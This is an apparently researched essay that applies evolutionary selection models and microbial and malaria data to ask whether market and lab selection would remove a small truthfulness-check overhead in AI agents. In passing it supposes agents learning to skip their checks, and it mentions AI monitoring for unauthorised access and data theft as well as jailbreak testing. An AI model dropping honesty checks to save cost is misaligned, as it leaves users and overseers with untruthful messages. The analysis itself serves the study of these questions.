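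A variant can even do better when conditions change than it would under any one set of conditions. In *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014) modelled an environment that switches at random between two states. In one state each type does better when it is rare, and in the other each does better when it is common. The first state therefore helps a new mutant spread at first but holds it back once it is common, while the second hinders it at first but can help it take over later. Switching between the states at suitable rates gave the mutant a higher chance of taking over than either state did alone. This effect requires the cost of a trait to depend on how common the trait is. The cost of the checks might do so if, for example, customers began to expect truthful messages once most shops sent them.

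### Where the geometric mean fails

When luck plays no part, the geometric mean predicts the odds exactly, but it can be badly misleading in a small population. Song and Zhang describe a simulation in which a single mutant took over a population of 1,000 even though its geometric mean fitness, from first appearance to takeover, was 0.9936, an average cost of about 0.6% per generation.

The mutant had a 1% advantage while its share was below 99% and a 10% disadvantage above that. The advantage raised its share through the middle range, where selection changes the share most. The disadvantage began only when about ten rivals were left. With so few, chance matters more than even a 10% difference, and the last rival eventually died out. The geometric mean gives every generation equal weight, so it includes the full disadvantage from the many generations near the end, even though they had little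 effect on the mutant's share.

The example is unusual because the mutant's fitness depended on its own share, not on outside events. It was also a single run that ended in a takeover, so it shows that this outcome can happen but not how often. But the same bias appeared when conditions changed on a fixed schedule. Song and Zhang started a mutant at 50% of a population of 1,000 and gave it several generations of disadvantage, then the same number of generations with an advantage that exactly balanced it. The mutant's geometric mean fitness was 1, yet its average final share over 500,000 runs was below 50%. The gap grew as the two periods got longer and was smaller when good and bad generations alternated.

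They propose a different measure, *effective fitness*, based on the average change in share that selection causes in each generation. The mutant that took over has an effective fitness of 1.002, a slight advantage. Calculating the measure requires the mutant's share in every generation, so it can be used to explain past changes but not to forecast whether the refund agents' checks will survive.

### Why large swings can be an advantage

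So far, the trait has been the only difference between the variants. Real competitors also keep improving in other ways, and a large population may contain many competing improvements. McEnany and Good modeled this case with ten billion organisms that reproduce without mating. The environment alternated between two states every 100 generations. Some new mutations gave a steady 3% benefit. Others gave the same average benefit, but helped more in one state and either helped less or did harm in the other. Mutations whose effects differed greatly between the two states took over about 10 to 100 times as often as the steady ones.

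This is surprising because the successful mutations persisted through several cycles and spent about as long in bad conditions as in good ones. If only their average effect mattered, they would have had no advantage. In models where mutations spread one at a time, those with steady effects often do better.

The difference arises because lineages compete to accumulate improvements. The whole population keeps getting better, so a lineage with just one advantage soon falls behind and survives only if its descendants acquire more. A mutation that arises at the start of a good epoch makes its lineage grow quickly. A larger lineage acquires its next improvement sooner, when its competitors have had less time to advance, and that lead helps it acquire later improvements too. When the environment changes, the original mutation becomes harmful, but the lineage already has its lead, and later setbacks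 have less time to compound than the early gains did.

Mutations that arise at the start of a bad epoch suffer the same effect in reverse. The two do not cancel, because good timing raises the chance of success exponentially while bad timing can only lower it towards zero. Averaged over all starting times, the well-timed cases dominate. If mutations with swings are rare and the environment alternates regularly, McEnany and Good find that they are favoured over steady ones by a factor of roughly

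exp(Δτ/2) / (Δτ)

A swing of 10% and epochs of 100 generations give a factor of about 15. With epochs of 10 generations, Δτ is 1 and the advantage is negligible.

Irregular epochs make the effect larger. In some simulations with enormous populations, rare mutations whose effects varied widely between epochs were up to ten billion times as likely to take over as mutations with steady effects. An advantage that large depends on an extremely lucky sequence of epochs. When such mutations are common, the advantage remains but is much smaller, because many lineages benefit from the same good epochs and compete with one another.

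Something similar could happen to the refund agents. Suppose a vendor launches an agent with the checks just as the regulator begins to issue fines. Many shops adopt it, so more developers work on it, and it gains a better payment system and a faster way of finding orders. When the fines stop, the checks are an overhead again, but these improvements keep the agent ahead of its competitors, and anyone who copies it copies the checks too.

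In the second half of each epoch, the lineages that eventually succeeded tended to be those that had by chance picked up mutations suited to the next environment. An agent that adds costly checks late in a period of lax enforcement may therefore be in a better position than its current results suggest.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to small overheads. First, new mutations in the model are beneficial on average. Large swings can make up for a lower average benefit, but the results do not directly show that a trait with an average cost would spread. The lasting boost from a well-timed mutation is also much smaller than its temporary benefit, so it could plausibly offset an average cost of a fraction of a per cent, but probably not one of 10%. Second, the effect depends on lineages keeping their traits together. McEnany and Good left out the mixing of genes between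 lineages, and note that it could break up the combinations behind many of their results. Developers would break up such combinations in the same way if they copied a successful agent's payment system but not its checks.

### Losses that a good epoch cannot undo

The odds in the equations can recover from any value, however low, but in a real population the number of carriers cannot fall below one without reaching zero, and then no carriers are left to multiply. Ashcroft and colleagues include this in their basic model, where a type that has disappeared never comes back without new mutations.

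A single bad epoch can therefore eliminate a trait that is beneficial in the long run. Suppose the checks bring an average *benefit* of 1%, again with a swing of 10%, so that they are a 9% disadvantage in bad epochs. In a market of 10,000 refund agents, half of them carriers, a bad epoch of about 100 rounds reduces the carriers to one. If the regulator resumes the fines soon afterwards, there may be no agents left with the checks, even though keeping them would have been better on average. Cvijovic and colleagues suggest that this may often make it hard for populations to keep traits that are useful only in some conditions.

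Lean variants can disappear in the same way. If an epoch that favors the checks lasts long enough, every remaining agent has them, and they stay when they become costly again until somebody builds an agent without them. By Danino and Shnerb's formulas, agents with the checks have a 22% chance of taking over the market if they start as half of 10,000 agents and the cost averages 1% over random ten-round epochs. With a constant cost of 1%, their chance would be practically zero.

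Changing conditions can also make one type disappear much sooner. When two types are equally good on average, luck alone takes on the order of N rounds to leave only one of them, or about 10,000 rounds in this market. When conditions swing, a new variant that takes over does so in about 500 rounds on average. An average cost of 0.01% barely changes this. If the market starts evenly split, that cost makes the lean variants only slightly more likely than not to win, and the contest still ends quickly. So if a slightly costly trait disappears within a few hundred rounds, that is weak evidence that its average cost was responsible, because the trait may have had a higher cost during one epoch.

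The outcome depends on whether anything reintroduces the missing type. In *Dynamic Fitness Landscapes in Molecular Evolution*, Wilke, Ronnewinkel and Martinetz modelled self-copying molecules with a continuing supply of mutations. The population closely followed each new set of conditions when change was slow, and adapted to their average when change was fast. In the models in *Evaluating the maintenance of disease-associated variation at the blood group-related gene B4galnt2*, a study of house mice, the mutation rate had little influence when conditions were constant or changed rapidly. It mattered more when they changed slowly, because the favoured type had time to take over and only a new mutation could then bring the others back.

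*Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (2025) models mutations that are useful for a time but harmful on average. In the model, these mutations spread when conditions favour them and usually decline before taking over. An old mutation can spread again only if the right environment arrives before its last copy is gone. Mutations that exactly reverse an earlier change are improbable except in very large populations. Repeated environmental changes can leave a population with many harmful variants at noticeable frequencies, because conditions keep changing before selection has finished spreading or removing them.

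A *reset* is a change that reverses a trait's cost or restores its frequency, undoing earlier selection against it. While some carriers remain, reversing the cost is enough to bring the trait back. Even if only one refund agent in 10,000 still runs the checks, a 9% benefit returns carriers to half the market in about 100 rounds, provided this agent's line survives its first few rounds. Once no carriers remain, a benefit of any size has no effect until somebody writes the checks again or restores an old version that has them. Developers can do that far more easily than mutation can rebuild a lost gene, but they first have to know the checks existed and have a reason to want them back.

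## What do experiments with microbes show?

Researchers can check these calculations directly with microbes. Microbes go through several generations a day, millions fit in a flask, and researchers can freeze samples and count later which variants were spreading. The biologist Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment follows twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, all descended from one clone. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where glucose is the only food. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations.

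### Losing the ability to use ribose

The ancestor of the twelve populations could also live on ribose, a sugar that this medium does not contain. Cooper (2000) found in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* that all twelve populations lost this ability within 2,000 generations, or about ten months. Here the cells that can use ribose are the carriers, and those that cannot are the lean variants.

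Cooper measured the disadvantage of being able to use ribose by growing seven newly arisen mutants without that ability, each in competition with the ancestor. The mutants' growth rate was 1.4% higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 1.8%), so a mutant doubles 1.014 times while the ancestor doubles once. Ribose users therefore leave about 0.97% fewer copies per generation, which happens to match almost exactly the disadvantage from the refund agents' checks.

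The mutants also arise unusually often. A mobile piece of DNA sits next to the ribose genes, and when a copy of it inserts further along, the cell can lose everything between the two copies. Cooper estimated that such deletions occur in 5.4 of every 100,000 cells per generation. Single-letter mutations would occur in the ribose genes at about a fifteenth of that rate, and few of them would disable the genes.

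For an effective population of 30 million, these measurements give three different predictions for how long half the population takes to lose the ability.

| What drives the loss | Generations until half the cells have lost it |
|---|---|
| Selection alone, starting from one mutant | 1,774 |
| Deletions alone, with no advantage | about 12,800 |
| Selection and frequent deletions together | 781 |

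The first row uses the simple formula without the high deletion rate. Starting from a single mutant, the ratio of mutants to ribose users has to grow 30-million-fold, at about 1% per generation. Cooper gives 18,519 for the second row, but that figure uses a base-2 logarithm, and the steady decay of the ribose users calls for a natural one. The third row starts from Cooper's finding that about one cell in 2,000 was already a mutant after a day's growth. Deletions are much too rare to spread the loss by themselves, but they more than halve the time selection needs, because selection no longer has to start from a single mutant.

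Even the third prediction is too slow for most of the populations. It implies that mutants should have made up about 6% of each population at generation 500, but by then they had taken over seven of the twelve. Uncertainty about the mutants' advantage doesn't explain the difference, because even with an advantage of 1.8%, the top of the confidence interval, they would take about 600 generations to make up half of a population.

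Cooper attributes this to other mutations that were spreading at the same time, with advantages of about 10% each. These bacteria do not exchange genes, so when one of the big improvements arose in a cell that had lost ribose use, the loss spread with it. The loss became a *passenger trait*, one that spreads because it is inherited together with a larger advantage, whatever its own effect. In a few populations the ribose users temporarily recovered, presumably because a big improvement had arisen in a cell that could still use ribose. At generation 2,000, one population still contained about 1.5% ribose users, whereas the formula predicts fewer than one in 100,000. The formula gave the right outcome and roughly the right timescale, but it was badly wrong about individual populations.

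It is unclear why cells benefit from losing the genes for using ribose. Cooper found about the same benefit whether a deletion removed 2,000 letters of DNA or 7,000, which rules out the energy saved by not copying unused genes as the explanation. Gene length would therefore have been the wrong measure of the disadvantage of ribose use, and an AI agent's computing bill could likewise be the wrong measure of a disadvantage in the agent.

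The result is repeatable. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* reports that *E. coli* in other glucose experiments often evolve deletions of the same genes, and it describes another population in which such a deletion took over. Cooper suggests that some laboratory strains that cannot use ribose may have lost the ability in this way while researchers were propagating them.

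Ribose was an exception. Cooper tested the bacteria on 93 substrates, and although their performance declined on several of them, complete losses were rare. Over 10,000 generations, a variant without an unused ability needs a fitness advantage of only about 0.22% to grow from a single cell to 99% of a population of 30 million. Most of the unused abilities therefore probably reduced fitness by less than that. The genes may also have had other uses, or cells without them may have kept losing to cells with bigger improvements. Whatever the reason, the bacteria kept most of their unused abilities at least partly intact after thousands of generations under constant conditions, in a population larger than any plausible market of refund agents.

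Adaptation in Lenski's experiment has not finished. Growth rates had not levelled off after 80,000 generations, according to a University of Michigan profile of the evolutionary biologist Jianzhi Zhang.

### Yeast in changing media

In 2020, Piaopiao Chen and Zhang published an experiment in which yeast evolved either in constant media or in one of two changing environments, each with five media. Beneficial mutations took over less often when the medium changed. The expected cause was *antagonistic pleiotropy*, in which the same mutation helps in some conditions and does harm in others, but it left a detectable signal in only one of the two changing environments. Zhang's group describes the experiment this way in the peer-review file published with its much larger 2025 study, *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*.

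The 2025 study began with existing data from experiments on yeast and *E. coli*. Researchers had made many mutations in chosen genes and compared each mutant's growth with that of the normal form. *A new theory of molecular evolution* (2025), the university's press release, reports that more than 1% of the mutations were beneficial. At that rate, if conditions never changed, over 99% of the mutations that take over would be beneficial, and genes would evolve much faster than they do in nature. Zhang's group built its model to explain this gap. In the model, beneficial mutations usually decline before they can take over.

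To test the model, the group let some yeast populations evolve for 800 generations in a single medium and others for 80 generations in each of ten media. A generation lasted three hours, so each treatment took about 100 days. The populations in changing media ended up with far fewer beneficial mutations.

This is unsurprising given the formula for the odds. In 80 generations, selection can reduce a type from 99% to 1% of the population only if its fitness cost is at least 11%, whereas 800 generations are enough for a cost of 1.1%. A mutant with a 5% advantage that starts as one cell in a million reaches only about one in 20,000 after 80 generations, but in a constant medium it would pass 99% in fewer than 400.

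One reviewer of the study was concerned that most of the measured benefits appeared to be below 1%, close to the limit of detection, so a slightly stricter test might reclassify many of those mutations as neutral. Zhang's group repeated the analysis with stricter cut-offs, and also with a tenth of the measured rate of beneficial mutations, and reached the same conclusion. The reviewer also noted that the main dataset left out genes that cells cannot live without, where mutations are more likely to be harmful. The group replied that these are fewer than a fifth of all genes, so including them would change little. Another reviewer questioned whether a few genes could represent a whole genome, and a third pointed out that mutations may have different effects in nature than in a laboratory medium. The group acknowledged both limits.

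The yeast experiment also has weaknesses. The researchers sequenced only one clone from each population, so some mutations that they counted as having taken over may still have been rare. They argued that this would make the difference between constant and changing media look smaller than it was. The difference was statistically significant in only five of the ten changing environments when each was tested separately, although the pooled result was clearer.

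A reviewer also pointed out, more importantly for small costs, that the experiment could not show whether the beneficial mutations became harmful after the medium changed or merely stopped helping. In response, the group narrowed its claim to say only that frequent changes prevent beneficial mutations from taking over. The difference matters for the refund agents because selection against a cost only pauses while the cost is absent, but its progress is undone if the cost becomes a benefit.

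Olivier Tenaillon, a peer reviewer, noted that the result depends on how fast conditions change. The group's simulations covered changes every 2 to 200 generations, but the experiment used only one interval. It therefore does not test the boundaries that the theory predicts between fast and slow change.

### Beyond single-celled organisms

All the data in the 2025 study came from yeast and *E. coli*, and according to the press release, the findings may not apply to multicellular organisms. The manuscript suggested that changing conditions might matter even more for those organisms. Tenaillon replied that the opposite could be true, because a long-lived organism meets many different conditions during its life and natural selection acts on their combined effect. Similarly, if a vendor judged its refund agents on six months of results, a fine that applied for two weeks would change the measured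 cost of the checks only slightly.

Washington State University's *Rapid adaptation in fruit flies has evolutionary implications* (2022) describes an experiment in which fly populations kept adapting as their environment changed over roughly ten generations. More than 60% of the genome evolved, directly or indirectly. By the simple formula, a variant needs an advantage of about 4% per generation to go from 40% to 50% in ten generations, so the experiment provides little evidence about costs of 1% or less.

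### Chloroquine resistance in Malawi

Outside the laboratory, chloroquine resistance was a large benefit to malaria parasites while the drug was in wide use, but became a disadvantage once the drug was gone. Chloroquine was once a cheap and effective treatment for malaria, but resistant parasites spread as its use continued. In 1993, Malawi became the first African country to stop using it as standard treatment, when it was failing in more than half of cases, according to *Patterns of chloroquine use and resistance in sub-Saharan Africa*.

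*Return of chloroquine-sensitive Plasmodium falciparum parasites and emergence of chloroquine-resistant Plasmodium vivax* cites a rise in the susceptible form of the main resistance gene in Malawi, from under 15% to 100% within 13 years of chloroquine's withdrawal. Most of the rise came early. The review *Azithromycin plus chloroquine* reports that field sampling in 2001 found no parasites with the resistant form. In 2005, chloroquine successfully treated 79 of 80 children.

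These figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of resistance. If the resistant form fell from 85% in 1993 to 1% in 2001, the ratio of resistant to non-resistant parasites more than halved every year. Assuming, purely for illustration, that a parasite lineage passes from one person to another six times a year, the cost was about 12% per transmission. That is far larger than the small overheads at issue for AI systems, and it explains how selection could reduce the resistant form to 1% in perhaps 50 rounds of transmission.

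Susceptible parasites were still uncommon in Papua New Guinea eight years after it removed chloroquine from its official treatments in 2010, but they were spreading about as fast as in Malawi. *Lack of significant recovery of chloroquine sensitivity in Plasmodium falciparum parasites* found the susceptible form in 11.7% of parasites in the town of Wewak in 2018, up from 2.3% in 2016, so its odds had multiplied by more than five in two years. The estimate is rough, since it comes from a few hundred patients in one place, but it fits the slow start of the S-shaped curve. At that rate, the susceptible form would pass 50% in a little over two more years.

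Genetic evidence in *Azithromycin plus chloroquine* suggests that the change in Malawi also depended on susceptible parasites that had persisted undetected in people without symptoms and multiplied once the drug was gone, so the resistant parasites did not have to mutate back. Parasites may persist this way more often in Africa, where transmission is higher and many people have partial immunity that lets them carry parasites without falling ill and seeking treatment.

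Withdrawing a drug may not always be the only reason the susceptible form returns. In Ethiopia, where 191 of 195 samples had the susceptible forms of two resistance genes, the replacement treatment may also have favoured them. If so, the measured disadvantage of resistance would be partly an effect of the new drug.

### Applying the results to AI systems

The formula for the odds applies to software as well as microbes, but the numbers put into it have to come from the system being studied. Several of those numbers can't be estimated well from microbes.

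Larger populations produce far more lean variants. In a population of 30 million cells, the ribose deletion arises in about 1,600 new mutants every generation. At the same rate, a market of 10,000 refund agents would produce one agent without the checks about every two rounds. Only about 2% of such agents would found a lasting line, so the average wait for one that does would be about 90 rounds.

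The contrast is much greater without the unusual deletion rate. If only one in a hundred ordinary mutations in the ribose genes disabled them, the bacteria would still produce a successful mutant in only about 50 generations, while the market would take more than 140,000 rounds. Developers can also remove the checks on purpose, but how fast bacteria lose a useless ability does not show how fast a market would lose a small overhead nobody had noticed.

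Findings about trade-offs are just as hard to apply to AI systems. Zhang's group found signs of trade-offs in at least nine of its ten changing environments. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, tested 80 single mutations in *E. coli* on different foods and found that only 11% were helpful on some foods and harmful on others. Among the beneficial mutations, the figure was about 4%. These mutations had arisen under weak selection, unlike those that spread in Zhang's yeast, and testing on different foods may miss trade-offs that appear under other kinds of change. If trade-offs are rare for AI systems, most changes in the market will make a small overhead larger or smaller without turning it into a benefit, and selection against it will continue, but faster or slower.

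Some systems can also adjust to new conditions without any change in what they inherit. This ability is common in organisms but often unhelpful. The supplement to *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* cites studies of gene activity in which most of these adjustments made organisms less suited to a new environment. A refund agent might do better if it could read the regulator's announcements and run its checks only while the fines were in force. The checks would then add no overhead at other times, and selection would have much less to act on.

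## How many rounds do model releases supply?

A bacterium completes a generation each time it divides, so researchers can calculate the number of generations from how much a culture has grown. Rounds of selection among AI models are harder to count. Releases are the most visible events, but a release completes a round only if the success of existing models affects what later models inherit.

Suppose the refund agents check statements before sending them because the developer of their underlying model trained it to do so. The developer also sells an otherwise equal model without this habit. If the model with the habit sells slightly worse, and the developer therefore bases more of its next models on the other, selection has gone through one round. But if the developer chose the model with the habit as the starting point for its successor before any sales figures arrived, the successor inherits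 the habit without selection, and the odds of carriers don't change.

### Overlapping generations

Developers often start work on a new model before they know how the last one performs after release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On 7 August, 29 days later, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already run internal evaluations of an upcoming model, Astra. Lessons from customers in those 29 days may have influenced the last stages of Astra's training, but they can hardly have influenced the choices OpenAI made before training began.

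Overlap lowers the number of rounds. If a model's results arrive too late for the next model but in time for the one after, a round lasts two releases, and 17 releases supply only about eight rounds. Likewise, an animal generation lasts as long as it takes offspring to have offspring of their own, however many other births happen in the meantime.

### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI also measures how long each model leads its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The 17 leaders from Claude 3 Opus up to June 2026 held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting of them, OpenAI's o1, held it for 98 days. The lead had changed again by September 2026, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GPT-6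 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

The 17 changes of leader probably represent fewer than 17 rounds, because Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change, even one within the margin of error. Since late 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, or roughly two points every seven weeks, while the uncertainty range for a single leading model can be six points wide. In the July 2026 figures, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. When Epoch recalculated the index in September, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead. The index is too imprecise to establish which of these two models is better, so it can't be used to detect a 1% handicap in one of them.

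The index also does not show whether anybody built on a high-scoring model, because it measures only ability. In the Epoch AI table from September, OpenAI made 12 of the 17 leaders, and in eight of the 17 changes one OpenAI model overtook another. In the other nine, the new leader came from a different company. Its developers may have imitated the old leader, but they are unlikely to have started from its weights. Some of the eight changes within OpenAI also look doubtful as rounds. GPT-5 Pro, for instance, looks more like a stronger setting of GPT-5 than a new generation.

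A single company's releases show a similar pace. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in six numbered steps, or one every eight weeks. Counting all companies' releases would overstate the number of rounds. Epoch's index covers 168 models released since the start of 2023, but many of them competed side by side. Ten companies that each release a model in the same month supply ten candidates for one round.

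Google's recent releases have come faster still. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon replaced the earlier Gemini 4 Argon in Google's Gemini app. Releases roughly two weeks apart leave little time to watch one model in use, draw conclusions and train another. The four models may therefore be closer to parallel versions than to four successive generations, although Google could still use early feedback to adjust the last stages of training.

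Such releases also differ by far more than 1%. In the comparison by Artificial Analysis, Neon scored one point higher than the previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Neon produced about 15% more output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) per task, but each task cost about 17% less because Google charged less per token. A customer who switched from Carbon to Neon to save money would have had no reason to notice whether checking statements added 1% to the cost of either model.

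Releases may not keep coming at this pace. In August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that meeting stricter security standards had been very costly and had delayed the company's research. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold while it evaluated smaller ones. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. If this requirement added two weeks to every seven-week interval, the number of rounds per year would fall by more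 than a fifth.

### Lineages of open models

Commercial developers rarely say exactly what one model inherits from another, but open models are better documented. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a model's page can name the model it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these links to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models on the site in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

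Long chains of inheritance are rare. Laufer and colleagues counted chains in which each model is a *fine-tune* of the one before, meaning that someone trained the earlier model further.

| Length of chain | Number of chains |
|---|---|
| Two models (parent and child) | 191,072 |
| Three models | 40,922 |
| Four models | 10,965 |

The number of chains falls by a factor of about four or five with each added model. If the last ratio continued, chains would run out after about ten links. Laufer and colleagues also found some models nearly 40 generations deep, but they used a broader count that includes compressed copies, small add-ons called adapters, and merges, which blend several models into one. They traced each merge through only its first listed parent. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, but a few lineages evidently run much deeper than most.

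A more typical family began with IBM's base model Granite 3.1 and had grown to 147 models when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot. The base model had 18 children, 13 of them compressed copies. Only two of the 18 had any descendants, and the whole tree spanned five generations. Counting models would make the population look very active, even though its longest line of descent had only a few steps.

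Selection can remove a trait from the whole population only if most lineages go through many rounds. If the deepest lineage dropped the checks in its thirtieth generation, every careful model in the shallower trees would still have them.

The records can both undercount and overcount rounds of selection. They miss any inheritance that developers did not log, and they treat different sizes of the same company's model as unrelated, so the true chains may be longer. But a link shows only that somebody built on a model. A hobbyist who modifies the same model 40 times without comparing it with an alternative creates 40 generations without any selection. Popular models presumably attract more developers to build on them, so success affects inheritance somewhat, but the depth of a lineage is better read as an upper limit on the rounds it has gone through. Many models also differ from their parent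 models in similar ways, which is a sign that developers change some traits on purpose.

### From rounds to years

The formula for the smallest removable cost converts these counts into thresholds. If all 17 changes of leader were full rounds, selection could reduce a trait from 99% to 1% only if the trait cost at least about 42% per round. With 40 rounds, as in the deepest Hugging Face lineages, the threshold would be about 21%. If only the eight changes in which one OpenAI model overtook another count, it would be about 68%. Even if all 168 models in Epoch's index had followed one another in a single line, the threshold would be about 5%.

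The refund agents' checks cost 1%, which takes 914 rounds to remove by the same standard. At one round every seven weeks, that is about 120 years. If only half the models had the habit at the start, it would take about 60 years. The table gives the results for other speeds.

| One round every | Time to remove a 1% cost | Smallest cost removable in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 352 days (GPT-4's lead) | 880 years | 59% |
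| 14 weeks (every second change of leader) | 245 years | 22% |
| 7 weeks (every change of leader) | 123 years | 12% |
| 12 days (Google's pace in autumn 2026) | 30 years | 3% |
| 1 week | 18 years | 1.7% |
| 1 day | 2.5 years | 0.25% |

The first and third rows partly support the argument from speed. The lead now changes about seven times as often as it did in GPT-4's day, and another sevenfold increase would mean one change a week. Even at that pace, a 1% cost would take almost two decades to remove, if nothing else about the models or the market changed.

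These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume a constant cost, faithful inheritance, a ready supply of lean variants and a population large enough for luck to average out. A handful of leading models is too small for that, so even extra centuries would not reliably remove a 1% cost.

The waits in the table would be far shorter if every developer built its next model on whichever current model was cheapest to run. A 1% overhead would then be a very large disadvantage, and a few releases would be enough to remove the habit. The comparison between Neon and Carbon suggests that selection between releases is much less precise. When models differ by 15% or more in several respects, a 1% overhead rarely determines which one developers choose.

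### Selection inside the laboratory

The most serious objection to the estimate of 120 years is that releases are only the visible part of development. Between releases, a laboratory saves *checkpoints* (copies of a model at different stages of training) and compares the results of different training recipes (mixtures of data, settings and methods). If each comparison counted as a round, a laboratory might go through hundreds of rounds before a release.

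Laboratories select among versions. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used work by more than 70 outside experts to build tests around weaknesses in earlier checkpoints. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) with that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported a new evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Some candidates fail late. OpenAI halted the roll-out of one new model over safety concerns, the subject of the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Internal work is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, spending by OpenAI's researchers on coding agents has recently been doubling about once a month.

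To remove a 1% cost between February 2024 and June 2026, the period covered by the 17 leaders, a laboratory would have needed slightly more than one complete round a day. Making many comparisons does not guarantee that many rounds, because rounds have to follow one another. A laboratory that saves 100 checkpoints and releases the best has run one round with 100 candidates. All 100 learned from much the same data and rewards, so probably either all or none have the habit of checking, and picking the best leaves the habit as common as before.

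The choice of a checkpoint also affects later models only if developers train them from it or on its outputs. Changes to the recipe last longer, since a laboratory can carry a successful recipe from one run to the next. The number of rounds inside a laboratory is therefore closer to the number of successive recipe decisions than to the number of checkpoints. Outsiders cannot count those decisions, but there could easily be several between two releases, and perhaps dozens. With ten per release, the 120 years would shrink to 12.

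Each decision could also favour the cheaper version much more strongly than a 1% difference in copying would. Suppose a laboratory compares two versions of a model, one with the checks and one without, and keeps the one that appears cheaper to run. The checks add 1% to the running cost, while other differences and measurement error make each version's result vary at random with a standard deviation of 5%. The laboratory then keeps the version without the checks about 56% of the time. A 1% difference in copying would favour that version only 50.25% of the time.

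If the variation comes from the tests, the laboratory can reduce it by averaging more test runs. With 100 runs of each version, the standard deviation falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the lean version comes out ahead 92% of the time. If the variation comes from training, the laboratory would have to train each version 100 times, which is feasible for small models but hardly feasible for the largest. A laboratory can therefore remove a small overhead very quickly if it has a version without the habit, measures running costs precisely and cares about the difference. But it is then close to removing the habit on purpose, and the number of rounds matters little.

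Overheads that nobody is looking for are less likely to be removed. Internal comparisons favour whatever the laboratory measures, and many of them test ability or safety, with running cost as one consideration among several. A version with the checks might even score higher on a test of honesty. Selection inside the laboratory would then make the checks more common while selection in the market made them rarer, so it would be wrong to add up the two kinds of rounds as if they all pushed in the same direction.

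Laboratories also accept large overheads when they have a reason to. OpenAI's statement on pacing describes a system that watches its most capable models during training and testing for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. The company estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, about 20 times the overhead of the refund agents' checks. This is not a direct test of selection, because the monitoring is separate from the models and is not a trait that one model passes to the next. But the company required it within weeks of a security incident, knowing that the overhead was large. A developer equally willing to accept overhead for truthful messages could go through hundreds of internal rounds and choose the model with the checks in most of them.

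## Does copying agents supply many more rounds?

Training a new model takes a laboratory weeks or months, but anyone who runs an agent can copy it in seconds. A vendor with one refund agent on Monday could have a million by Friday. If the copies are identical, they supply no rounds of selection, because either all of them run the checks or none do. The odds of carriers therefore stay the same whichever copies the vendor keeps.

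Lo and Zhao describe how OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. For about 88 hours, the agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the most promising results. This was a kind of selection among mathematical ideas. It would have acted on the agents' goals only if the agents had differed in their goals and the successful ones had passed theirs on. Even if each of the 88 hours had supplied a full round of that kind, selection could have reduced a costly goal from 99% of agents to 1% only if the cost was at least about 10%.

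Running more copies in parallel is a poor substitute for running more rounds. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent can produce several variants of itself in each generation and keep the best. Extra variants speed up adaptation, but even in the most favourable case the gain grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 variants to 10,000 roughly doubles the gain. On harder problems the gain levels off.

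### What a copy inherits

A round of copying counts only if the copies differ in something they pass on. Rana and Singh list prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies as things that could persist from one agent to the next.

How a lean variant of the refund agents arises and spreads depends on where the checks come from. They might come from a line in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions an agent receives before its first task. A vendor can then make a lean variant by deleting the line, and every copy of that variant lacks it too. If the checks come from the model's weights, every agent running on the model has them, and a lean variant appears only when somebody fine-tunes the model or switches to another. An agent might also learn from experience to skip the checks and record this in its memory. That change spreads only if new copies start with the same memory instead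 of a blank one.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the organism more strictly, as a whole trained model with its weights frozen at deployment. A million agents running the same model with different prompts would then count as one organism, and rounds would occur only between models. This definition seems right for a trait in the weights but too strict for one in a prompt.

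Self-revision without a rival does not count as a round, but it is common. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of self-improving multi-agent systems, reports that the most widely used method is reflection, in which a language model reviews earlier work and proposes changes. The same model produces and judges the candidates. Evolutionary algorithms do supply rounds, because they keep an explicit population and select among its members over many generations.

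### Rounds that last a day, an hour or a minute

Rounds can be very short where agents do differ in what they pass on. The table shows how long a constant cost would take to reduce the share of carriers from 99% to 1%.

| One round every | Time to remove a 1% cost | Time to remove a 0.1% cost | Smallest cost removable in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2.5 years | 25 years | 2.5% |
| Hour | 38 days | 1 year | 0.1% |
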